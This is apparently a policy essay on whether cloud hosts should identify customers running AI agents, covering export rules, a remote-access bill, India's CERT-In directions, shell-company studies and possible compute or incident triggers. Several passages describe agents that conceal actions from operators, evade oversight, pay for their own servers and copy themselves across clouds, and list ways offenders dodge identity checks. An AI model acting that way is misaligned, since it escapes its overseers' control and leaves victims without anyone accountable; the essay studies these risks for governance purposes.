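The November rule applies equally to training a model and running one. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives training as its main concern and hopes to stop companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) But it later describes the threshold as computing power suitable for "training or running" such models, and the licence depends on how much computing power the data centre supplies, whatever the customer does with it.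 The rule exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop's visitors, so agents are not exempt.

This improves on the 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to report only training. A Chinese company that rented a thousand H100s in Japan purely to run agents would now trigger the licence requirement, because the rule is based on capacity, measured in TPP, and applies as soon as the company has access to the chips. A rule based on the operations in a single training run would not cover this company.

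Most agents would still fall outside the licence requirement. In case A, the scaffold runs on a five-dollar server with no advanced chip, so the host needs no licence. In case C, where the customer rents AI chips for both scaffold and model, the host needs a licence only if the customer comes from a listed country and the total is above the threshold. An American or French company could rent 10,000 chips for its agents without any licence under this provision. A Chinese company could do the same in the United States if the export regulations do cover only overseas data centres.

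Case D, an agent on the customer's own hardware, involves no renting, so the remote-access provision does not apply, but older controls do. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May that advanced chips for a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent need a licence wherever the company operates. However, *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. A cluster of 760 H100s draws about one megawatt. If the estimate is right, smuggled chips could run a fleet more than a thousand times as large as the new threshold allows, and no foreign host can identify who owns the machines.

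The model provider in case A and the managed agent platform in case B both run on advanced chips, but their customers never rent the chips directly. Whether the rule covers those customers depends on what counts as access.

### Buying access to a model

The new provision covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power "to or for" a listed company. Read broadly, that includes access through a model provider whose chips process the company's requests, even if the company controls no servers and cannot install software. The provision would then apply if a listed company in Shanghai paid a model provider in Japan to answer its agents' requests.

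The Bureau of Industry and Security's older position supports a narrower reading. For years it held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server, provided they cannot download the software or receive its code. Buying access to a model is much the same, since the model's parameters stay with the provider. Wiley concludes that the new rule "materially narrows" the Bureau's earlier stance without overturning it entirely. A model provider could therefore still argue that it sells answers rather than computing power.

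Even on the broad reading, few accounts would qualify. A customer would have to occupy the equivalent of 760 H100s, which means generating roughly 800,000 tokens a second by DeepSeek's figures. A threshold in TPP is also hard to apply when customers do not rent individual chips. A single chip may answer requests from dozens of customers at once, and the provider would have to work out each customer's share. The most likely large case is a Chinese model provider or agent platform that rents more than 760 chips overseas to serve its own users. That company is itself the listed customer, so its host needs a licence. As under the 2024 proposal, the host would not have to look into the people whose agents use the model.

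The November rule also removed another possible basis for controlling access to models. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the parameters of certain advanced models to the list of controlled items. The government never enforced that rule, and the Bureau has now removed the entry for model parameters, according to Morrison Foerster. A lawyer who wanted to treat use of a model as access to a controlled item would have to base the argument on the chips that run the model.

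American model providers have their own reasons to turn away Chinese customers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November that both American AI companies and the government were restricting the methods Chinese developers had relied on, and its headline mentions access to tokens as well as chips. The companies' restrictions are business decisions that they can relax, and they create no duty to identify anyone.

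### Screening remote users of chips sold to China

A second rule applies to chips that the United States allows into China. In January the Bureau published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made it possible to export some chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200. Exporters must meet several conditions. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States.

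One condition in the text filed with the Federal Register requires the company that receives the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, including people and organisations that the export regulations already bar from receiving controlled goods. A data centre in Shenzhen that imports H200s and rents them out must therefore screen the people who log in.

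The January rule does not treat agents separately, and the condition applies equally to a remote user who trains a model and one who runs it. The condition is meant to keep certain users out, so once the Shenzhen data centre has established that a customer is not on a prohibited list, it has no reason under the condition to monitor the customer's agents. The data centre also has to do the screening itself. The Bureau can refuse further licences if it discovers a breach, but American inspectors have limited access in China, which makes breaches harder to discover.

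### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule regulates remote access indirectly, by controlling the shipment or transfer of chips. AIAIAI.FYI overstates the rule's scope by describing it as treating remote access as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill introduced by the New York congressman Mike Lawler, would regulate remote access directly. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and the bill would amend it to add remote access.

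The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service, from a different location than the item. It addresses uses that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, including some that involve automated cyberattacks or the evasion of human oversight. Executive Order 14110 had used both dangers to define the AI models that most worried the Biden administration.

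This list is closer to people's worries about agents than anything in the November rule. An agent that finds and exploits weaknesses in strangers' servers is carrying out an automated cyberattack, and an agent that conceals its actions from its operator is evading oversight. Since the definition depends on access to the hardware, it could plausibly cover a customer who runs such an agent as well as one who trains its model. Commerce could also apply the definition to chips in American data centres, because a shipment abroad would no longer be required.

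However, the bill would mostly authorize Commerce to write regulations, and its effect on hosts would depend on what those regulations required. A cloud provider cannot tell from a customer's passport whether an agent will try to evade human control. To enforce a rule based on harmful uses, Commerce would have to specify what evidence of those uses providers should look for, or rely again on nationality and quantity, as it did in November. It would also remain open to dispute whether a customer who sends a request to a model has "access" to the chip that processes it.

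The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. It had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it under "More Legislation On The Way".

### How widely to define cloud services

The argument for a wider definition is that a company that cannot rent 760 chips can instead rent a managed platform or buy access to a model, and these may be better than bare chips for running agents. A law that covers only hardware rental inconveniences companies that want to train models but leaves companies that want to use them a convenient alternative. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives a similar reason for the November rule, which is meant to stop companies from circumventing chip controls through remote computing. The same reasoning extends to a Chinese company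 that uses those chips indirectly through a model provider.

The industry's objections are mainly about cost and lost business. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, along with bank loans put on hold. Not all of this comes from customer checks, because the licences for Singapore, Malaysia and the other added countries also disrupted shipments. But cloud companies can reasonably expect some foreign customers to prefer a supplier without American chips if every contract requires an investigation of the customer's owners. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how data centres are added up.

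If the definition included every hosted model, providers would have to run many more checks. A model provider may have millions of customers who spend a few dollars a month, and tracing the ultimate parent of each would cost far more than most of the accounts bring in. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made much the same complaint about the 2024 proposal. Providers have also built their services around the Bureau's longstanding view that using hosted software is not an export.

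These objections are strong for small accounts and much weaker for large ones. A customer whose use of a model takes up hundreds of chips normally negotiates a contract, and the provider will want to know who is paying. Congress or Commerce could cover such customers by explicitly including hosted models and setting a threshold in tokens or spending, which providers already measure for billing. That would remove the advantage of buying model access over renting chips without imposing checks on every hobbyist. It would do little about a small fleet of dangerous agents, because a threshold low enough to cover them would make the industry's complaint about cost apply in full.

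## Whether identifying the account holder finds the person behind an agent

The second premise is that the customer a host identifies is the person responsible for the agent. The 2024 proposal and the export controls both take account of a customer's owners, but generally not of the people the customer serves. A dishonest customer can also give a false name or use someone else's account.

### Four people who may be behind an agent

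Customer identification records the account holder, which is the person or company that contracts with the host, and a company's beneficial owners. The agent builder sets up the scaffold and chooses the model and tools, and the end user tells the agent what to do. After an agent has done harm, an investigator will usually want to identify the end user, or the builder if the agent did something nobody asked for.

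| Example | Account holder | Beneficial owner | Agent builder | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer with one server | The freelancer | The freelancer | The freelancer | The freelancer |
| Start-up running agents for others | The start-up | Founders and large investors | The start-up's engineers | Thousands of subscribers |
| Hijacked account | The victim | The victim, or the owners of the victim's company | The thief | The thief |
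| Agent that rents its own server | Nobody the host can name | Unknown to the host | Whoever set the agent up | Perhaps the builder, perhaps nobody |

A freelance translator who rents a five-dollar server and has OpenClaw answer her clients' emails fills all four roles herself. If the agent starts sending one client's contracts to another, the host can look up the account and call her. In this case, identifying the account holder does find the person behind the agent, provided she gave her real name.

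Suppose a start-up rents servers from a cloud company and runs sales agents on them for 5,000 small businesses. If one of these businesses tells its agent to send out fraudulent invoices, the cloud company can trace the traffic only as far as the start-up. Checking the start-up's beneficial owners does not help, because the business is one of its customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reads the 2024 proposal's 25 percent ownership test as including the people who control an investor with a stake that large. On that reading, the cloud company might have to verify a partner in a venture capital fund who has never used the start-up's product, but not the business that sent the invoices.

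The proposal would cover the 5,000 businesses if the start-up counted as a reseller, since resellers must identify their own foreign customers. The Coalition complained that Commerce had not explained when a company that combines rented capacity with other functions stops being a reseller. A start-up that gives each subscriber a server to install software on looks like a reseller, but one that offers only a text box for instructions probably isn't, even though its subscribers can send the same invoices.

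Checks on a company's account may not identify the employee behind an agent. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company that must verify its customers under a 2022 rule, asks that at least one contact on each account complete the verification. According to its *FAQs*, the account's administrator may nominate any user to do this. A firm with 200 engineers could nominate one who has never worked on its agents.

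In a hijacked account, the verified name belongs to a victim. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" in stolen logins for rented infrastructure, often for dormant accounts. A thief who buys one can start an agent on an account that passed every check when its owner opened it. Rechecking the owner's documents would not expose the thief, but a record of login IP addresses might if logins suddenly came from a different country. A careful thief would avoid this by connecting through a proxy near the victim. The 2024 proposal would require hosts to keep such a record for foreign customers.

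### Agents that pay for their own servers

Some hosts accept cryptocurrency without asking who is paying, so an agent with its own wallet can rent a server from them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) applies that term to AI systems that earn money online, pay for their own computing and copy themselves across cloud platforms. The paper considers them a near-term possibility, but notes that today's agents typically depend on computing power that a human operator provides.

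A few people have already built parts of this. Alby (2026), a company that makes bitcoin wallet software, publicised an agent running on OpenClaw that created a "child" bot and paid for its own infrastructure in bitcoin. The agent obtained both parts of case A by renting a virtual private server for the scaffold from LNVPS and buying access to a model from PayPerQ. Alby called this the first autonomous AI purchase recorded on either service. The company has a commercial interest in the story, and a single demonstration is weak evidence that agents could support themselves for long.

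Conway Cloud is a marketplace designed for such purchases, where agents can buy Linux servers without a human creating an account or approving the payment, according to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless. The project's template for an agent, called the Automaton, regularly checks its wallet, economises when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero. Conway's documentation describes the service as "infrastructure where the customer is AI". Each agent generates a wallet when it first starts. The wallet serves as its identity, and the agent registers it on a public blockchain. The documentation also says that the agent's creator has full rights to audit it. So each agent starts with a person behind it, but the wallet does not reveal that person's name.

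Larger companies are making automatic payment easier, though not specifically for servers. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare is testing a system that charges agents a small fee each time they use an online service. Agents pay in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and no human has to sign up or enter a card number. The test is open only to eligible buyers and sellers in the United States. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents use their own wallets to bid for computing power on a decentralised market, because ordinary cloud companies require human payment methods.

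An American host that followed the 2024 proposal could not sell a server to an anonymous buyer paying from a crypto wallet. An agent would need a willing person to sign up on its behalf, or a stolen or invented identity. Because the agent is not a legal person, a court would probably treat whoever deployed it as the customer. The proposal would not affect a foreign host that sells servers for bitcoin.

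Investigators might still find the deployer by tracing the first funds in the agent's wallet. Someone usually has to put them there, and that person may have bought them on an exchange that checks its customers. The exchange, rather than the host, would then have done the KYC check. Tracing becomes less useful once the agent earns its own income, or if the funds pass through several wallets on the way.

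### How offenders evade identity checks

The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives, concluded in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) that the identity checks required by Executive Order 13984 would be "unlikely to decrease" foreign hackers' abuse of American servers.

The committee's main reason was that the most dangerous offenders are the best at avoiding such checks. State-backed hackers can pass as Americans by connecting through a compromised American computer or a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another address. They can also give an American postal address and internet phone number. Applying the checks to foreigners gives them another reason to pose as Americans. Hackers can also break into existing accounts, and the committee noted that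 one reseller administrator's stolen login might open dozens of customers' accounts.

People who briefed the committee also expected side effects. Demand for convincing identities would enlarge the market for stolen ones, and hosts that stored more personal data would expose more of it in a breach. Some offenders would move to foreign hosts that do not cooperate with American investigators. Dissidents in authoritarian countries might avoid American servers for fear that their own security services would obtain their details, and other foreign customers might prefer Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei. They also complained that the plans did not clearly address customers of foreign resellers, a gap Commerce tried to fill in its 2024 proposal.

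NSTAC had little data to support its conclusion. It relied on briefings, saw no rigorous study of the trade-offs, and found nothing that would let it compare cloud companies with banks. One government official admitted having no data on whether the requirement would be useful. The White House had also asked for ideas that kept a "voluntary, private sector-driven operational model", which made the committee unlikely to endorse a compulsory scheme. The version it judged included national identification numbers. Commerce later dropped them, but that does not affect the main objection.

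The finding applies only partly to agents. A fraudster who wants to run an agent anonymously can use every method the committee described. But many operators, like the translator, have no reason to hide, and their agents may do damage by mistake. Hosts are much more likely to have the right name for these people than for a foreign intelligence service.

### What a check costs

According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Coalition contrasted this with a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells software for such checks. The banks took 31 to 210 days to complete a review, at a cost of $500 to $4,500.

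These figures probably describe different work. Commerce's estimate comes to about $117 for an hour of labour, whereas the banks' 31 to 210 days presumably include long waits for clients to send documents. Almost all the banks in the survey had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees managing their KYC programs, and most completed between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. At those rates each employee finishes at most eight reviews a month, which suggests that the clients were companies with complicated affairs rather than people opening ordinary accounts. A bank's review also covers more than identity, which was the main concern of the 2024 proposal.

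But $39 is probably too low for some cloud customers. The Coalition pointed out that cloud companies rarely ask about beneficial owners and that most companies' ownership is not public. Tracing the people behind a venture capital fund could easily take more than 20 minutes. The proposal would also require cloud companies to keep the information up to date, so they might have to pay to check the same customer more than once.

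The estimate per check also leaves out the cost of building the system. One member of the Coalition thought a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering and more than $1 million to build one. Commerce assumed that each provider would have between 100 and 1,000 affected new accounts a year. A $1 million system works out to $1,000 per account for 1,000 accounts and $10 per account for 100,000. The checks would therefore cost big cloud companies much less per customer than they would cost small hosts, unless the small hosts could buy a ready-made service.

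The cost of a check matters most for the cheapest servers. A $39 check would use up nearly eight months' revenue from a customer paying five dollars a month, and a $500 check more than eight years' revenue. A host that rents out AI chips for thousands of dollars a month could afford either. Hosts can therefore most easily afford identification in case C, where the customer rents chips for the whole agent, and least easily in case A, where the scaffold needs only a small server.

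### Whether firms carry out the checks

Firms do not always ask for identification when the rules require it. The best evidence comes from the trade in shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and sign contracts. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to trace these companies to their real owners.

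*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman that tested whether firms selling shell companies follow this standard. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent 7,146 emails to nearly 3,800 firms in more than 170 jurisdictions. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm required. The researchers randomly varied the consultant's nationality and some of the wording to see whether firms took more care with riskier customers.

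The researchers counted a firm as compliant if it required a certified copy of a photo identity document, usually a passport, and as partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more firms.

| Firm's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Required certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
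| Required uncertified photo identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Required no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22 percent of replies offered a company without asking for identification. American firms seldom answered, but more than 40 percent of those that did asked for none. A customer had to approach an average of 11 firms in the first round, and 10 in the second, to find one willing to sell an untraceable company. Findley and colleagues think this difference may be too small to matter, particularly because the two pools of firms differed. But they found no improvement after a decade in which many countries had tightened their ownership rules.

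Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries. In the first round, customers had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore centres, but only about 10 in OECD member countries, which are mostly wealthy. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a companion study covering 176 countries, reported the same pattern. Findley and colleagues suggest that international pressure on the tax havens may explain it. They also compared firms' behaviour in 2010 with a score for each jurisdiction's laws. Firms under stricter laws tended to be stricter, but the score accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation.

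Firms' compliance depended partly on the wording of the emails. Zimmerman reports in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the first round, that reminding firms of the international standard had no significant effect. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, improved compliance in the United States. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality reduced compliance. Zimmerman concludes that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit the firms.

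Someone who wants to run an agent anonymously could buy one of these companies and open a cloud account with its genuine registration papers. The 2024 proposal would also require the host to identify the company's beneficial owners, but the host may have no reliable record to check the customer's answer against. Egan and Heim would have hosts consult government registries, but Findley and colleagues found that many entries in the British registry were obviously false, including one that gave "Heaven" as the country of residence.

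Some cloud hosts might neglect their checks in the same way, and an offender needs to find only one. If a tenth of hosts asked for no identification, someone who tried 20 at random would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that didn't ask.

Still, cloud hosts could do better than the firms in the experiment. A cloud company can build the identity check into its sign-up page, so that employees can't waive it for a promising customer. Many countries did not regulate sellers of shell companies, so some of the firms that ignored the international standard may have broken no national law. The researchers also judged firms by their emails and did not complete any purchases, so some firms might have asked for a passport later.

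### India's rule since 2022

India already requires cloud companies to identify their customers. The *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), issued on 28 April by CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, apply to data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers and VPNs. These companies must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, who owns the customer, why it wants the service, the dates of hire and the IP addresses it uses. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

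The directions apply to Indian and foreign customers alike, so a host need not work out who is foreign first. Unlike the American proposal, they also require customers to state a purpose. But a customer could write "AI agent" or just "business", and the directions do not require the host to verify the answer. Providers wanted more time to build their systems, and CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) postponed the validation of names, addresses and contact numbers to 25 September.

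Amazon's cloud business complied. AWS's *Manage accounts in India* explains that customers with an Indian contact or billing address must pass an identity check before they can use any service. They choose a main purpose for the account and supply the number of an official document, such as a tax card, a driving licence or a certificate of incorporation. An organisation must also name a director or another person in charge. AWS checks that the document number is valid and that the name matches. This check probably costs far less than a bank's review of a corporate client, but it requires official records that AWS can check the number against.

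Several VPN companies refused to comply. ExpressVPN (2022) announced in June that it would remove its servers from India because storing customers' names and the addresses they used would break its promise of privacy. Customers could still get Indian internet addresses through servers in Singapore and the United Kingdom, and the company said they would notice little difference. Business Standard's *Surfshark to shut down servers in India over govt's new CERT-In rules* reported a similar move by Surfshark. In The Record's *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law* (2022), Nord Security said it would also leave if the government did not change its position. The responsible minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had already told VPN companies that would not follow the rules to "pull out of India".

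The government later tried to restrict the companies' apps. Tom's Guide's *Top VPN becomes the latest to be hit* (2025) reported that Apple and Google had removed six VPNs from their Indian app stores at the government's request. It called this the first major enforcement of the VPN rules, which had taken effect more than two years earlier.

Agent hosts could split in the same way. Large cloud companies with offices and business customers in a country have good reason to obey its rules. A small host that sells privacy can leave and serve the same customers from abroad, and the move would hardly affect an agent that works entirely online. The government would also have less control than it had over the VPNs, because an agent on a rented server does not need an app from Apple or Google.

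### Deterrence and later investigation

Supporters of identification can accept much of this evidence and still favour the checks. They argue that even imperfect checks deter some offenders. The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* explains that cybercriminals do not want their names connected with their activities. Buying a stolen login, a false identity or a shell company takes money and time, and an offender may have to do it again whenever a host closes the account. A state agency can easily afford this, but a petty fraudster running hundreds of agents on five-dollar servers may not be able to.

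The checks could also help after an attack. CERT-In said it issued its directions because hosts sometimes lacked the information investigators needed or could not readily provide it. NSTAC considered identifying attackers more feasible after an incident than at sign-up, although the work is often slow and expensive. An offender who gives a false name may still use a real payment card, or log in from an address they have used elsewhere. Some government officials told the committee that standardised customer records would make it easier to monitor threats. Companies replied that nobody had proved the records would help investigators, and neither side offered figures.

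The argument that identifying account holders helps investigators is strongest for operators who use their own names. If the translator's agent floods a hospital's booking system with requests while she is asleep, a verified telephone number could shorten the disruption. But the host may already have a working number and a payment card even if no law requires it to verify them, so a new rule would help mainly with hosts that collect very little.

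If an account was hijacked, investigators can at least use the record to warn the account holder, who may be able to say when the unusual activity began. If an agent rents its own server from a host that doesn't ask for a name, there is no such record, and investigators would have to start from the agent's wallet or the companies whose services it used. If offenders increasingly choose hosts that ignore complaints, stricter checks at cooperative hosts will help less.

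For the start-up with 5,000 subscribers, the cloud company's record would lead investigators only to the start-up, and they would then have to ask it which subscriber gave the agent its instructions. NSTAC noted that resellers may hold more technical data on their customers than the underlying host does, and a start-up that runs its customers' agents is in a similar position. The start-up could probably answer if it kept a log linking each agent to a subscriber's account. Legislators could require such logs without making the cloud company verify all 5,000 subscribers, but a subscriber who signed up with a false name and a stolen card would still be hard to find.

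## What could trigger a duty for agents instead of training runs

A host that knows its customer's real name still needs a rule for when it must act on that information. The conditions in the 2024 proposal and the November export rule do not depend on whether the customer runs an agent. Researchers have suggested other conditions, first for training and later for deployed systems, and each would cover a different group of customers.

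### From training runs to deployments

Egan and Heim wanted to tie KYC duties to a threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations developers count to measure the size of a training run. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models were that large, and their developers could afford the checks. A cloud provider would begin the checks before a customer reached the threshold. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power or raise it if society became better at coping with them.

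In this scheme, deployment is the innocent explanation for heavy use. One of Egan and Heim's warning signs is usage that looks like training from a customer who promised only to deploy a model. A customer who declared ten thousand agents and ran that many would not trigger this warning.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, included deployment as well as training. They described four roles for a compute provider:

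- As a securer, it protects models and data from theft and attack.
- As a record keeper, it stores basic information about who used how much hardware, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- As a verifier, it actively checks who its customers are and whether they are telling the truth about what they run.
- As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off computing power for customers who break the rules.

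A verifier needs a rule about which customers to check, because it can't wait for a request as a record keeper can. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. One of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

Heim and colleagues limited the scheme to the most advanced AI systems and left out companies that only sell access to a ready-made model. The model provider in case A, where the scaffold runs on a cheap server and calls a model elsewhere, would therefore have none of the four roles. They add that the roles could still help if lawmakers wanted to regulate such companies. They also suggest that deployment thresholds could depend on factors such as the scale of the deployment, the system's access to the internet or physical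 equipment, and its ability to act with little supervision. Access and autonomy are much of what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot, but the paper leaves the thresholds themselves to later research.

Chan and colleagues applied the idea directly to agents. They proposed that a compute provider that noticed a customer running agents on a large scale could ask for proof that the customer had taken certain "visibility measures": identifiers that show other parties they are dealing with an agent, real-time monitoring for bad behaviour, and logs of what the agents did. The proposal is meant for case C, where no model provider can see what the agents are doing. The customer would have to show how it supervises its agents, which is more useful here than proof of identity. Chan and colleagues do not say how many agents make a deployment large or what would count as proof.

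*Beyond Training* argues that identification and record keeping could extend to inference, but acknowledges that nobody has worked out how. A customer who trains a large model is easy to identify and commits to a long job, whereas inference consists of a vast number of small requests, many of them written by other programs. The paper also compares the existing thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the revoked American order required reports above 10^26, but neither attaches any duty to inference.

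### How much computing an agent uses

A rough calculation shows how agents compare with these thresholds. Suppose an agent uses a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning the ones that take part in processing each token. The model does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter:

2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token

If the agent processes a million tokens an hour, day and night, then over the 8,760 hours of a year it uses

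2 × 10^11 × 10^6 × 8,760 ≈ 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

Ten thousand such agents use about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is more than the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of the American one, which about 57,000 agents would reach in a year. Both thresholds apply to training, so this compares only amounts of compute.

The calculation leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows as the agent's record gets longer, and this makes the estimate too low. Two other simplifications make it too high. The calculation assumes that agents work around the clock, which few do, and it ignores caching, by which providers save the results for text the model has already processed so that rereading it takes much less computation. A million tokens an hour is about 280 a second, 14 times the rate at which DeepSeek's users received text, so most of these tokens would be ones the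 agent reads or rereads. If the true figure were six times larger, the ten thousand agents would pass the American threshold.

Unlike a training run, a fleet of agents can run indefinitely. If a host kept a running total of operations, any customer who stayed long enough would reach 10^26, and the ten thousand agents would do so in just under six years. A threshold for agents therefore needs a time limit, such as a year, or has to measure the rate of computing. Running this fleet would take about 1,400 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 percent of their full speed, nearly twice the 760 or so at which the November export rule applies. A data centre in Japan would need a licence to supply that many to a Chinese company, even though the company's agents would take years to reach 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both the rate and the total, because a customer who moves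 a job from one provider to another may never reach the total at any of them.

In case A, the scaffold's host does almost none of this computing. Even at a generous 100 billion operations a second all year, its five-dollar server would perform about 3 × 10^18 operations, less than 0.2 percent of the agent's share. The model provider does the rest. If that company rents its chips, a compute threshold would identify it rather than the people running the agents, which is the same limitation the 2024 proposal has.

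### Five possible triggers

Two imaginary customers show how the possible triggers differ. A retailer runs ten thousand harmless sales agents on rented AI chips. A hacker uses a five-dollar server to run one agent that calls a commercial model and breaks into strangers' computers.

| Trigger | The retailer's 10,000 agents | The burglar's one agent | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Covered if the threshold counts inference and is low enough | Missed | A few large customers |
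| Type of workload | Covered | Covered if the host can recognise an agent | Everyone who runs an agent |
| Capability of the model | Covered if the model is on a list | Covered if the model is on a list | Users of the strongest models |
| Kind of customer | Covered if the retailer belongs to a listed group | Covered if the burglar belongs to a listed group | The listed groups, and anyone a host must check to find them |
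| Reported incident | Not covered until something goes wrong | Covered once a victim complains | Operators who attract complaints |

Compute used is the easiest of these triggers to measure, because hosts already bill for it and customers can hardly falsify the figure. A high threshold would cover large fleets of agents and exempt small customers. A threshold low enough to cover a single agent running for a year would also cover almost anyone who rented an AI chip for two months, including scientists and film studios that run no agents, because one H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed performs that many operations in about seven weeks.

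As with the November rule, customers could stay below a threshold by dividing their agents among several hosts. Egan and Heim point to a precedent in banking, where customers broke up large cash transactions to avoid the reports that banks must make above $10,000 a day. Hosts could compare customer lists, but they warn that American antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing them. A regulator could compare them instead. Chan and colleagues mention, in another context, that the US commodities regulator collects the identities of large traders so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. Hosts could similarly report large agent fleets to a government office, though the office would need a way to tell when two accounts belonged to the same customer.

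Any fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated. According to *Beyond Training*, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year, and the amount that identifies a highly capable deployment will fall too. If the computing needed to run an equally capable agent fell at that rate, a threshold that covers fleets of ten thousand agents or more this year would cover only fleets of ninety thousand or more in two years. The paper's comparison with banking suggests letting a regulator set and revise the number, rather than writing it into a statute.

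A duty could instead depend on the type of workload and apply whenever a customer runs an agent, however small. Such a duty would cover both the retailer and the burglar if the host could recognise an agent, which is a separate technical problem. It would also cover the freelance translator whose OpenClaw agent answers her email, along with thousands of hobbyists. Lawmakers would first have to agree on what counts as an agent.

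Regulators could narrow the definition to agents with the means to do damage. Chan and colleagues list some signs that an agent has gained significant influence, including large payments, many sub-agents (further agents that it starts for parts of its task) and connections to many physical systems at once. These are better guides to possible harm than the number of tokens. But the list is meant for the company operating the agent, and a host that only rents out a server would usually have to rely on what the customer told it. Chan and colleagues also suggest concentrating on businesses, perhaps above a certain size, rather than personal agents. That would exempt hobbyists, but also individuals who use their agents to commit crimes.

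The third possible trigger is the model's capability. Anyone who ran a model that was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for example, would have to accept checks, even for a single agent. This seems a natural response to the burglar, who needs a capable model much more than a large number of chips. A similar approach already exists as company policy. *Beyond Training* reports that Google keeps its cloud customers' prompts and responses for 60 days when they use certain designated models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

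The weakness of this trigger is that customers can make a model more capable after its developer has tested it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such improvements "non-model gains". Some come from using more computing power for each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Others come from a better scaffold, which costs little compared with training a model. Anyone can copy a scaffold once its design is public. A list of dangerous models would therefore miss some dangerous agents built on unlisted models.

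A capability trigger also suits some hosts better than others. A model provider knows which model a customer is using. In case C, the customer chooses the model and the host may not know which one it is. In case A, the scaffold's host runs no model. The burden would fall on customers of the strongest models, which are general-purpose products that most of those customers use for ordinary work. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some less advanced models already raised concerns about chemical weapons without needing massive computing power. They left those models out of their scheme because covering them all would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

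Rules based on the kind of customer can apply before an agent has done anything. The usual criteria are nationality and sanctions lists, and Heim and colleagues add a history of breaking the rules. These criteria would miss a criminal with no record. They also burden people who have done nothing wrong, both members of the listed groups and everyone else the host must check to find them, a complaint the Internet Infrastructure Coalition made about the 2024 proposal.

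For agents, a better category might be companies that run them for other people, such as the start-up with 5,000 subscribers. Those companies would then have to keep the logs linking agents to subscribers. Their cloud provider would only have to find out which of its customers run agents for others, and it could ask them. Fraudulent customers would lie, but an established start-up would have little reason to.

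The last trigger is a reported incident. When a victim, the police or another company complains, the host must identify the customer, preserve its records and investigate. Like a bank's report of a suspicious transaction, this trigger depends on what someone did. It applies however many agents a customer runs, and customers who attract no complaints are not investigated. If the burglar's victims can trace the attack to his server, the host has a reason to act even though he uses hardly any computing.

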